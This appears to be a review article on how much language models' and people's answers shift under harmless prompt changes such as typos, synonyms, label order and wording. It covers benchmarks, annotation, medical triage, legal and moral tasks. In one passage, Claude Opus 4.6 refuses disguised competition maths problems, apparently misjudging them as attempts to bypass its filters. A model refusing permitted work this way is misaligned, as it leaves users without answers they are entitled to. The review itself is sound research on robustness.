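It is harder to tell whether this exceeds the variation from rerunning an unchanged template, because the table doesn't include such reruns. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. With this setting, an open model such as Gemma 2 should give almost exactly the same answers each time it runs on a researcher's own computer, so the templates probably caused most of its flips. But some of GPT-4.1 mini's flips could be noise, because it runs on a company's servers, where answers can vary even with greedy decoding.

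Greedy decoding exaggerates small effects, so many of the flips may also be on questions where the model was nearly undecided. That would help explain why the hardest science questions were the least stable.

Hua and colleagues make a good case that the very large swings in total scores come mostly from how answers are marked, but their case that individual answers hardly depend on the template is weaker.

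### Synonyms and grammar

The 12 templates changed the instructions but not the question. Kostić and colleagues changed the questions themselves, first with synonyms and then with different grammar, and tested 23 models. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and grammatical changes by 1.6.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score of every model that started above 63% by 7.8 to 10.2 points, regardless of its maker or size. The losses should vary more than that if each model were reacting to harmless changes in its own way. A simpler explanation is that the rewriting damaged about one question in ten for every model, for example by turning "hierarchy of needs" into "ladder of necessities". The models' ranking also hardly changed, as one would expect if the questions had become harder for all of them.

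On SQuAD, where models find the answer to a question in a passage, the loss from synonyms depended on how strictly the researchers marked:

| Measure | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the correct answer | 4.2 points |
| Partial credit for shared words | 3.4 points |
| Similarity of meaning | 1.8 points |

This supports Hua and colleagues' argument, although a measure that gives partial credit to wrong answers will tend to show smaller losses anyway.

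Rankings were less stable on SQuAD than on MMLU. Kostić and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. After grammatical changes, tau was 0.99 on MMLU, so only one or two of the 253 pairs among the 23 models swapped. On SQuAD it was 0.87, so about 16 pairs swapped. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 14th to 9th. Many models scored similarly on SQuAD's 1,000 questions, so some of these swaps may be noise.

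### Typos, spaces and quotation marks

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of changes and includes two leading commercial models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 (run at a temperature of zero) and GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning). The table shows how each change moved the average score on six multiple-choice tests, in percentage points. Without changes, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%.

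| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Common words such as "of" deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces inserted | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Words split in two | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Spaces around the prompt | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| A persona added | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| An emotional phrase added | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| Synonyms | −0.1 | −4.8 |
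| Different grammar | −0.4 | −5.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was almost unaffected by rewording and lost the most points when the text was damaged. GPT-5 lost several points from nearly every change except padding, but its losses varied widely between tests. For rewording, the 95% confidence interval for its largest loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so its apparent weakness there may come from only one or two of the six tests.

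Synonyms did not lower Claude Opus 4.5's score in this experiment, but they lowered the MMLU score of every strong model in Kostić and colleagues' experiment by about nine points. A different model did the rewriting in this experiment, and three experts rated about 98% of its paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5. This is a further reason to think flawed rewriting caused the drop in the earlier experiment.

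Each word had a 50% chance of being chosen for typos, far more than most people make. Romanou and colleagues counted a change as harmless if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept everything needed to find it. A model judge found only five failures in a sample of 2,400. But a changed question could pass this test and still be much harder for people to read, as the experiments with jumbled letters suggest.

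For open models, adding quotation marks changed scores the most. Putting five at each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the score fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. Most of these questions have four or five options, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%. A score of 10.7% means that the model either chose wrong answers more often than chance would or often gave no answer that the scoring program could read. The second explanation seems much more likely, because the program counted a letter only if it was inside a special tag.

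On a programming test, splitting words and making similar changes to the prompt cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken names into its programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs wouldn't run. These changes weren't neutral, because in a programming task the spelling of a name is part of what the user is asking for.

A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting any swap between neighbours, however close their scores. With spaces around punctuation, the rank correlation between the original and new orders was 0.91, slightly below the 0.94 produced by swapping two neighbours in a list of six. With extra lines around the prompt, it was 0.63.

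Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from changes of form. They split the variance into a part between questions and a part within questions. The first exists because some questions are harder than others, and the second because a model can get the same question right in one version and wrong in another. For example, a model might get 70% of questions right in every version, 10% wrong in every version, and each of the remaining 20% right in half of the versions. It would score 80% overall, so the total variance would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The part within questions would be 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 31% of the total.

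By this measure, changes in form accounted for about half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. In the example, the result would be the same if form had no effect and the model answered a fifth of the questions by coin toss.

### Misspellings in models that reason

A model that reasons before answering might be expected to notice a typo and correct it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested this with GPT-5.4, which can answer with or without a stretch of reasoning. They damaged one letter in 10% of the words, either by replacing it with a neighbouring key or by swapping it with the letter beside it. The table averages four tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic:

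| GPT-5.4 | Correct spelling | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| With reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Reasoning clearly did not remove the problem. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it makes the problem worse, but they used only 100 questions per test. With neighbouring keys, the loss was 5.4 points larger with reasoning than without. That difference could well be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 3.5 points if the four scores were independent. Using the same questions throughout probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but repeating it with more questions would give stronger evidence.

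Some of the misspellings also changed the question. If a swap turns 48 apples into 84, a model that answers for 84 hasn't made a mistake. Zhu and colleagues looked at arithmetic problems that four open models had solved when the spelling was correct. After letters or digits were swapped, the models got 77% of the problems wrong when a swap changed a number and still got 33% wrong when the numbers were intact, so altered numbers explain only part of the loss. But arithmetic is a poor test of sensitivity to typos unless researchers protect the numbers.

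*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on much stranger changes. It took problems from a difficult mathematics competition and disguised the text in 13 ways, such as spelling each word backwards or writing the problem around the edge of a rectangle. The prompts included instructions for undoing nearly all of the disguises. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 8%. Several open models' scores fell much more, including Qwen3 30B's, which fell by 47%.

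Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the disguised text as an attempt to bypass them. The change in form still has a large effect for the user, but that effect has little to do with mathematical ability.

GPT-5.4 did better on the disguised problems than on those with typos, even though reversed words look much harder to read. One reason is that reversing a word loses no information, so a model can recover every letter and digit if it works through the text for long enough. A wrong digit can't be recovered from the text. The disguised prompts also included an explanation of the change, which may have helped GPT-5.4, although Zhu and colleagues found that warning a much smaller model about typos lowered its scores. These disguises go well beyond ordinary reformatting, and they test a model's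 ability to decode text more than its ability to ignore a change of layout.

### Proposed causes

Models may have trouble with typos because of how text is split into tokens. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelt one breaks into several pieces that rarely appear together in the model's training data. Zhu and colleagues found that adding fillers such as "um" or "you know", which lengthen a prompt without breaking up any words, did almost no harm. Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on arithmetic problems was 84.5% with clean text, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with swapped letters.

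How much an error lowers accuracy depends on more than the number of pieces it breaks words into. Zhu and colleagues also imitated the mistakes that scanners make when they read printed text. These broke up more words than swapped letters did, but Llama 3.3 70B still got 91% of the arithmetic problems right, compared with 79% after swaps and 95% with clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors do less harm because they leave pieces in familiar patterns.

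They also propose that the broken pieces draw too much of the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the processing of the current one. They tested this by intervening inside four open models as the models read misspelt problems. When they restored only the attention pattern of the clean text, three of the four did significantly worse. When they restored only the clean tokens, one clearly improved. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Misdirected attention is therefore not enough on its own to explain the losses.

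Which text is damaged seems to matter more. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Damaging the relevant text lowered scores by 21 points, while damaging a stretch of the same length in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5, although the damage drew attention in both cases. One would expect this if the models were losing information they needed. A person would have the same difficulty if the typos were bad enough.

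Su and colleagues tested the effect of separators on a task in which the model looks up a word in a list of examples. Llama 3.1 8B got between 0% and 95% right, depending on the separator. Attention to the correct example was 25% higher when new lines separated the examples than when spaces did. This fits the idea that a good separator helps the model find the correct example, but the higher attention could also be a result of having found it.

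Another possible explanation is that models handle common forms of a question better than rare ones, even when the meaning is the same, because they learn to predict the next token in their training text. Golikov and colleagues cite *Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues, which found that the probability of a text strongly affects how well models handle it. This would explain why the familiar pieces left by scanning errors do little harm, and why a new line, the usual way to separate examples, works well. It doesn't explain why the exclamation mark was the best separator on MMLU for three of the five models, since hardly anyone separates examples that way.

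Besides the input, a model's uncertainty about the answer probably matters, because a small change to the prompt can change the answer only if another answer is almost as likely. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found a pattern consistent with this. They had one model answer 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and another score the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied much less between versions for instructions with higher average scores, and a linear fit explained 70% of the differences.

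Much of what Xie and colleagues call a scaling law could result from scores being capped at 100. An instruction that averages 98 has much less room to vary than one that averages 60. Some of their versions also added vague wording or a lot of unrelated background, so the changes weren't all neutral.

### Whether size and reasoning help

Larger models' scores are sometimes steadier, but not reliably. In the separator experiment, Llama 3.1 70B had smaller gaps than the 8B version on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but a larger gap on the test of common sense (40 points compared with 29). With quotation marks around the prompt, the same pair lost 10.5 and 21.6 points. The Qwen3 models showed no consistent trend with size, losing 7.2 points at 4 billion parameters, 16.5 at 8 billion and 4.6 at 32 billion.

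Kostić and colleagues found that larger models' MMLU scores fell more when synonyms replaced words in the questions, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, but this is poor evidence that size makes models more fragile. The smallest models' scores had little room to fall. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7%, about what guessing would score, and fell by 0.9 points. Among models that could do the test, the losses were similar in proportion to the starting score. Llama 3.2 3B lost 12% of its score and Qwen3 235B lost 11%. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less.

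Larger models seem to handle typos better. Neighbouring-key errors lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 11 points on a reading test and 18 on arithmetic. In a smaller test, Llama 3.3 70B lost about one point on each. Swapped letters still lowered the larger model's arithmetic score by 13 points, but some of those swaps would have changed the numbers in the problems.

The largest test of whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model less sensitive to changes in a question found only a small benefit. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer clean questions and questions with typos, deleted words or extra spaces, both with and without reasoning. The altered questions lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it, so reasoning reduced the loss from 2.8 percentage points to 2.4.

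Both losses are well below the 5.1 points that the model lost on average from the same three changes in the main experiment. This time Romanou and colleagues left out questions where the program couldn't find an answer in the model's text. They also pooled all the questions, which gave large tests more weight, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. But unreadable answers may well account for part of the difference, even for a leading model.

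The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their makers have since released stronger ones. We can't assume that the stronger models are steadier, because larger models were not consistently steadier in these experiments. But it is plausible, since the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only slightly on the disguised problems, at least when models have time to reason and the altered text keeps all the information they need.

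## Experiments that put the same changes to people and to models

The earlier experiments on people and on models used different questions and different changes, so their results are hard to compare. We can't tell from a 20-point gap between "forbid" and "not allow" in an opinion poll whether typos in a science question would lower people's scores. A fairer comparison gives people and models the same questions with the same changes. Few researchers have done this, and most of them tested models that companies have since replaced.

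### Annotators and models with the same instructions

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had people and models label short texts, a task called annotation, and varied the instructions. Five open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon3 7B and Mistral 7B) rated how offensive or polite the texts were, judged whether they were ironic, and identified the emotion in them. The people labeled only offensiveness and emotion, for about a tenth of the texts.

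The basic instruction for offensiveness asked for one of five labels, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Before seeing how people reacted, Li and colleagues sorted the possible changes into neutral ones, which they expected people to ignore, and sensitive ones, which they expected to matter more. The neutral changes included adding "please", misspelling a word, capitalising the labels and reversing their order. The sensitive changes included using different labels, defining them, asking for an explanation or a confidence score, and adding phrases such as "Please be careful with your rating". The comparison isn't circular, because the sorting didn't depend on people's reactions.

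Each model labelled each text 100 times under each version of the instructions, at a temperature of 0.6. The experiment with people used ten versions for each task, including the basic one. Ten annotators labelled each text under each version. Each annotator labelled 20 texts and saw only one version of the instructions for a task.

For every model and every task, the sensitive changes moved the answers more on average than the neutral ones did. The main exception among the neutral changes was reordering the labels, which often had a large effect.

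### Jensen–Shannon divergence

To compare the answers to two versions, Li and colleagues used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of answers is. If a share *pᵢ* of the answers use label *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Let *P* and *Q* be the distributions of answers under the two versions, and *M* the average of the two. The divergence is

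JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, because mixing them doesn't spread the answers out any further. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, if the distributions have no answers in common.

Suppose 80% of annotators call a text offensive under one version and 50% do under another, for an average of 65%. The entropies are 0.50 and 0.69 for the two versions and 0.65 for the average, so the divergence is about 0.05. Researchers often report the square root, about 0.23 here, with a maximum of 0.83. Li and colleagues' figures appear to be square roots, because they are close to what chance alone would produce on that scale.

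Over both tasks, the average divergence from the basic instruction was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.14 respectively. The number of answers explains much of why people appear less stable than the models and appear to react about equally to every change.

### Why ten answers inflate the human figure

Even if the wording makes no difference, two groups of ten people will seldom give exactly the same answers. With *n* answers to each version and *k* labels in regular use, chance alone produces an expected divergence, before taking the square root, of roughly

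(*k* − 1) / 4*n*.

With five labels and ten answers, this is 0.1, and its square root is 0.32, the same as the human average. With 100 answers, it is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1. People who ignored the wording would therefore score about 0.32, while an equally unaffected model would score about 0.1, or less if it used only one or two of the labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller human sample may have raised the human average.

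One of their changes, replacing "or" with "and" before the last label, serves as a rough check because it is so minor. Human divergence was still 0.31 for offensiveness and 0.32 for emotion, while the models averaged 0.06 and 0.03.

Chance variation also hides differences between the changes. The score is roughly the square root of the real shift squared plus the chance variation squared, so a real shift of 0.1 would raise the human score only from 0.32 to 0.33. The small spread in the human scores is therefore poor evidence that people respond to every change alike. The models' larger spread partly reflects the design, because Li and colleagues chose six of the nine changes for each task to cover the range from those that had moved the models most to those that had moved them least.

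A same-wording control would have made the comparison much clearer. Ten more people per text would follow the basic instruction, and the divergence between them and the original ten would show how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. Li and colleagues could also recalculate the models' results using ten randomly chosen answers from each model's 100, which would match the human sample size without any new data.

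### Which changes moved people

The better evidence about people comes from a chi-squared test that Li and colleagues ran on all the texts together. It compares how often people used each label under two versions, and a higher value means a bigger difference. For offensiveness, chance would produce a value of about 540, judging by the reported significance levels. In the table, the models' column shows the average of the five models, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

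| Change to the offensiveness instructions | Models' divergence | People's divergence | People's chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" instead of "or" | 0.06 | 0.31 | 563 |
| "offensiv" in the labels | 0.23 | 0.29 | 511 |
| Labels in capitals | 0.25 | 0.30 | 529 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.27 | 0.32 | 607* |
| "Please be careful with your rating" | 0.09 | 0.30 | 531 |
| Definitions added | 0.27 | 0.33 | 632* |
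| Confidence score requested | 0.35 | 0.33 | 612* |
| New labels, such as "mild" and "extreme" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 621* |
| Scale from 1 to 7 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 704* |

Reversing the labels shifted people's ratings. The paper's abstract says that typos and reversed labels affected people less than models, which is probably right, but readers could easily take this to mean that people ignored both. In the emotion task, by contrast, shuffling the labels had no significant effect on people, but misspelling them did. Telling people to be careful also changed the emotion labels they chose, although the same instruction hardly affected the models.

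Across the two tasks, two of the eight tests of neutral changes were significant, compared with six of the ten tests of sensitive changes. Chance alone would make about one of the 18 tests significant. So sorting the changes in advance predicted people's reactions fairly well, but not perfectly.

The test also treats every answer as independent, although each annotator labelled 20 texts. If one version happened to get a few strict raters, their strictness would show up in many answers and look like an effect of the instructions. This makes borderline results, including the one for reversed labels, less certain.

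The clearest contrast is in the offensiveness labels, where capitals and misspellings moved the models' answers well beyond what chance would produce but didn't detectably move people's. All of these tasks involve judgement, and people may be even steadier when a question has a right answer. Li and colleagues recommend testing more objective tasks next.

Llama 3.3 70B reacted least to the changes, but with the basic instruction its offensiveness ratings were further from people's than those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B (0.59 compared with 0.52). A researcher who wants a model to stand in for annotators therefore has to check both how much it reacts to such changes and how close its ratings are to people's.

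### Patient messages

Patients' messages vary a great deal in style, but a doctor's advice usually shouldn't depend on how neatly a patient writes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether models meet this standard. They altered messages in nine ways, including adding typos, spaces, hedges or colourful language, and swapping the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, then judged whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic, or receive a resource such as a lab test.

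MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported that all nine changes led to 7% to 9% more suggestions that patients manage at home. The paper's figures are less alarming because they separate changes of any kind from changes towards less care. For typos, Gourabathina and colleagues report a rate of 7.0% for changed recommendations about managing at home, but only 1.0% for reduced care, which was not significant. For colourful language, which had the largest effect, the rates were 12.9% and 6.5%.

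This experiment used clinicians' judgements as the answer key, so it can't show whether altered messages would have swayed the clinicians too. MIT News reported that the same changes did not affect clinicians' accuracy in follow-up work, and quoted Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, as saying that models are "fragile to changes that human clinicians are not".

The follow-up was probably MedPerturb, a collection of 800 medical texts that Ghassemi's group released the same month. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, started with 200 cases and altered them in three ways:

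- **Gender.** A model swapped the patient's gender or removed references to it, in cases where it shouldn't affect treatment.
- **Style.** A model made the patient sound unsure, with words such as "maybe", or more expressive, with words such as "wow" and "really".
- **Format.** Two copies of GPT-4 turned a case description into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and GPT-4 then summarised the patient's side of it.

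In MedPerturb, thirty-six medical students and four models answered the same three yes-or-no questions as in the earlier experiment. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. MedPerturb measures whether answers stay the same but doesn't judge whether they are correct, so it can't support a claim about accuracy. Students may also react differently from experienced clinicians.

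Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that gender and style influenced the models more than the students. They base this on *mutual information*, which measures how much a student's or model's answer to the original text helps predict its answer to the altered one. The students had higher mutual information on nearly every comparison.

Mutual information is a poor measure of stability when one side gives nearly the same answer every time. Suppose a model recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes its mind. It scores only 0.14 bits, because there was little uncertainty about its answers. A less stable student, who recommends it half the time and changes 10% of answers, equally in both directions, scores 0.53 bits. This matters here because most of the models rarely recommended managing at home, and for the cancer patients all four recommended a test or another resource nearly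 every time.

The figures for agreement between students and models suggest that style affected the students as well. The table shows how often the majority of students and the majority of models gave the same answer on managing at home:

| Source of the messages | Original | Unsure | Colourful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer patients | 38% | 54% | 94% |
| Posts on a Reddit medical forum | 54% | 62% | 84% |

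Agreement on the 50 cases from cancer patients rose from 38% to 94%, so the majority answer of the students or the models must have changed in at least 28 of them. Most of the models already answered no for nearly all of these patients. Most of the change must therefore have come from the students recommending home care far less often when the language was colourful.

They may have been right to do so. Someone who writes that a pain is "really, very" bad has described a worse pain, so the colourful versions were not all neutral. Either way, these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that changes of style left people largely unaffected.

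Changing the format had a clearer effect on people. When students read summaries instead of the original descriptions, they were over 30% more likely to recommend managing at home and 20% less likely to allocate resources. The models' average answers hardly changed. The students' individual recommendations on these two questions also changed about 20% more than the models'.

Some of the students' individual changes were noise. Agreement among the students was low, with a Fleiss' kappa between about 0.2 and 0.4 for the gender and style versions. If kappa is 0.3 and the answers are evenly split, two students reading the same text would disagree 35% of the time. But noise can't easily explain why the students' averages moved so far in one direction.

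A more likely explanation is that the conversations and summaries left out information. The simulated patient used everyday language and answered only what the simulated doctor asked. One of the cases used to instruct the students describes bleeding gums and corkscrew-shaped hairs, which point to scurvy. A patient might not mention the hairs unless asked. If details like these were missing, the students had good reason to think the patient was less ill, and a model that recommended tests regardless may have been over-invariant. Gourabathina and colleagues also suggest that information may have been missing, and that models may be better than people at interpreting text written by models.

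### The order of evidence in criminal cases

A comparison with a newer model gives a different result. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, read simplified versions of six real criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. Each case had one passage that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence, and the researchers varied which came last. Bessis and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, running each model 720 times to match the number of human ratings.

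| | Evidence of innocence last | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.4 |

People and both models gave more weight to the evidence they read last, but the effect on GPT-5.2 was about a third as large as on people. The evidence was the same in both orders, so a fair judge's rating shouldn't depend on the order.

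In half of the trials, people and models also gave a rating after the first passage. For people, this strengthened the effect of the later evidence. It lowered their final ratings by 0.5 points when the case ended with evidence of innocence and raised them by 0.4 points when it ended with evidence of guilt. GPT-4o's final ratings rose by 0.7 and 1.3 points in the two orders. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.3 points when evidence of guilt came last and otherwise stayed about the same.

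The comparison is imperfect because the people read the cases in Polish, while the models read an English translation. Most people also judged several cases, whereas the models started afresh with each one. These differences don't obviously explain why GPT-5.2 was so much less affected than GPT-4o, since both models read the same translations under the same conditions.

### Survey questions and scrambled text

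Tjuatja and colleagues tested only models and compared the results with earlier findings about people. They took questions from Pew Research Center surveys and altered them in ways known to affect people's answers, such as reversing the options or adding "don't know". They also made three changes that they expected people to ignore: replacing letters at random, swapping two letters inside a word, and scrambling all of a word's letters except the first and last. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each version 50 times.

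No model reproduced all five of the human patterns, and every model's answers shifted significantly after at least some of the misspellings. Additional training on human feedback, which companies use to make models more helpful, did not make their answers steadier. The trained version shifted more in 21 of the 27 comparisons where a Llama 2 model shifted significantly both with and without this training.

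The comparison with people is weak here because the evidence that they ignore scrambled letters comes mostly from research on reading, not on surveys. Some of the other rewrites also changed the content of the question as well as its form. In one pair, the first question was whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit, and the second was whether it is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid. A person or a model could answer those two questions differently without being inconsistent.

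Newer models might do better than people on badly scrambled text. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its score on Golikov and colleagues' disguised competition problems, which most people would find exhausting to read. To show that the disguises affect GPT-5.4 less than they affect people, researchers would need people's scores on both the original and disguised problems.

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. It applied ten kinds of change and simulated over 167,000 interviews. All nine models favoured the last answer option. Larger models were generally steadier, but rewording the questions still affected every model.

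People tend to favour the last option in lists they hear, not in lists they read. The models received text, yet the title calls their biases human-like. If a researcher used these models to predict the results of a written survey, the models' order effect could push the prediction in the wrong direction.

### Changes that call for a different answer

Comparing how steady people's and models' answers are can be misleading if the question itself has changed. Webson and colleagues gave people and models irrelevant or misleading instructions for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, a passage says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the second sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. That doesn't follow, so the right answer is no. But if the instruction asks whether the passage and the sentence share many words, the right answer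 is yes.

Each person received one test question before four control questions, so they couldn't work out the task from earlier examples. When the instruction was irrelevant, people mostly still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With a remark about Middle English between the two sentences, people got 79% right, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 67% for GPT-3.5 and 75% for GPT-4. People thus showed the same kind of success that earlier researchers had taken as a sign that models don't understand instructions as people do.

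When given misleading instructions, people usually did what the instruction asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 often still judged whether one sentence followed from another. GPT-4 was closer to people, though its results varied a lot between instructions. The older models' answers changed less than people's because these models ignored a change that mattered, so a test that only counted changed answers would have ranked them above people.

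Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also changed the question but kept the reasoning it requires. One kind of problem involves completing a pattern of letters. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *ijkl* should become *ijkm*, because the last letter moves forward by one. They gave 263 people and three GPT models problems of this kind with an altered alphabet. If *e* and *m* trade places, for example, *abcd* becomes *abcm*, and *ijkl* should become *ijke*. Altering the alphabet changes the correct answer, so the experiment tested whether people and models could still find it.

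On simple problems, people's accuracy stayed high with altered alphabets and alphabets of symbols, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. On complex problems, both people and models did badly even with the normal alphabet, so there was less room for a difference.

Lewis and Mitchell found the same contrast in some other tests. When they moved the blank in a grid of digits away from its usual corner, the models' accuracy fell sharply and people's didn't. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. In a test of matching stories, the order of the possible answers influenced the models but not people, and rewording the stories may also have affected the models more. Of these changes, only reordering the answers and rewording the stories are neutral, meaning that they leave the question the same.

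The models may have failed on the altered alphabets because they couldn't count along them reliably. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved problems with a shuffled alphabet about as well as people when it could run code to count. Without code, it did significantly worse. If counting was the problem, the weakness is narrower than a general inability to reason by analogy, although people solved the simple problems without a computer.

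### Where people are steadier, and where models are

People are steadier than models mainly when the change affects labels or layout and gives them nothing new to think about. In Li and colleagues' experiment, capital letters in the labels affected the models but had no detectable effect on people. The order of the answers to the story problems also affected only the models. Evaluators usually mean changes like these when they say that a person would hardly notice. That assumption is roughly right for such changes, though the results for reversed and misspelt labels show that people aren't perfectly steady either.

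The strongest sign that a model can be steadier than people is that GPT-5.2 was swayed less than people by the order of evidence. This may be because people have to remember the first passage while they read the second, whereas a model can refer back to the whole text. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o could also refer back and was swayed at least as much as people.

Both people and models change their answers when they get a different set of labels or have to state their confidence. They may also have more trouble with the same texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models' labels under 64 versions of a prompt with the labels of three human coders. The models' labels generally varied more between prompts on texts where the coders had disagreed, though the strength and even the direction of this pattern depended on the model. This suggests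 that some prompt sensitivity comes from ambiguous texts, where a small change to the prompt may switch a model from one defensible label to another.

Most of the evidence that people are steadier than models comes from tests of models released between 2022 and 2024. The newest model in the direct comparisons here is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the order of evidence affected it only about a quarter as much as it affected GPT-4o. If other kinds of sensitivity have fallen as quickly, people may no longer be steadier than the leading models, even when labels and layout change. Testing this would require giving the same changes to both again.

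## Experiments that vary wording, order and labels separately

In another comparison, people responded to moral dilemmas much more consistently than models did. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, worded dilemmas in two ways, so that "yes" to one version meant the same choice as "no" to the other. Most of the models tended to answer "no" to both versions, so the choice they recommended depended on the wording. People did not show this tendency.

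The news site 404 Media gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Someone who answers "no" to both has decided to stay in the first version and to leave in the second. The rewording reverses what "yes" and "no" mean, so a consistent person should give opposite answers to the two versions.

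Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that Cheung and colleagues first gave 22 problems to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. The researchers then rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and gave them to another 474 people. They also ran an experiment with everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models' bias towards "no" appeared in both of these later experiments, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. In a preprint, Cheung and colleagues identify GPT-4o as an exception.

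The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did, but this is a separate tendency, because a model that always favoured inaction would answer consistently, saying "no" to leaving the call and "yes" to staying on it.

Such wording can change people's answers to other questions, as it did in Rugg's poll with "forbid" and "allow", so the contrast between people and models may not extend far beyond dilemmas like these.

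The bias may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues found it in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version without that training or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. They made this comparison with only one family of models.

### Labels that reverse a model's apparent values

Changing only the labels can also reverse a model's choices. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's experiment, in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Takemoto had used the models' choices to infer values such as a preference for saving more people. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always chose (B) or gave no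 valid answer, and nearly all its apparent values reversed.

Those values came partly from how Takemoto's program had built the prompts. When the two outcomes differed in the number of people saved, Case 1 saved more people 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favor saving more people.

Oh and Demberg corrected this imbalance and gave four open models 50,000 scenarios in 16 versions. They changed the labels, reversed them, swapped the outcomes, altered separators and reworded the instructions.

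| Model | Answers that changed with "(A)" and "(B)" | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 12.6% |

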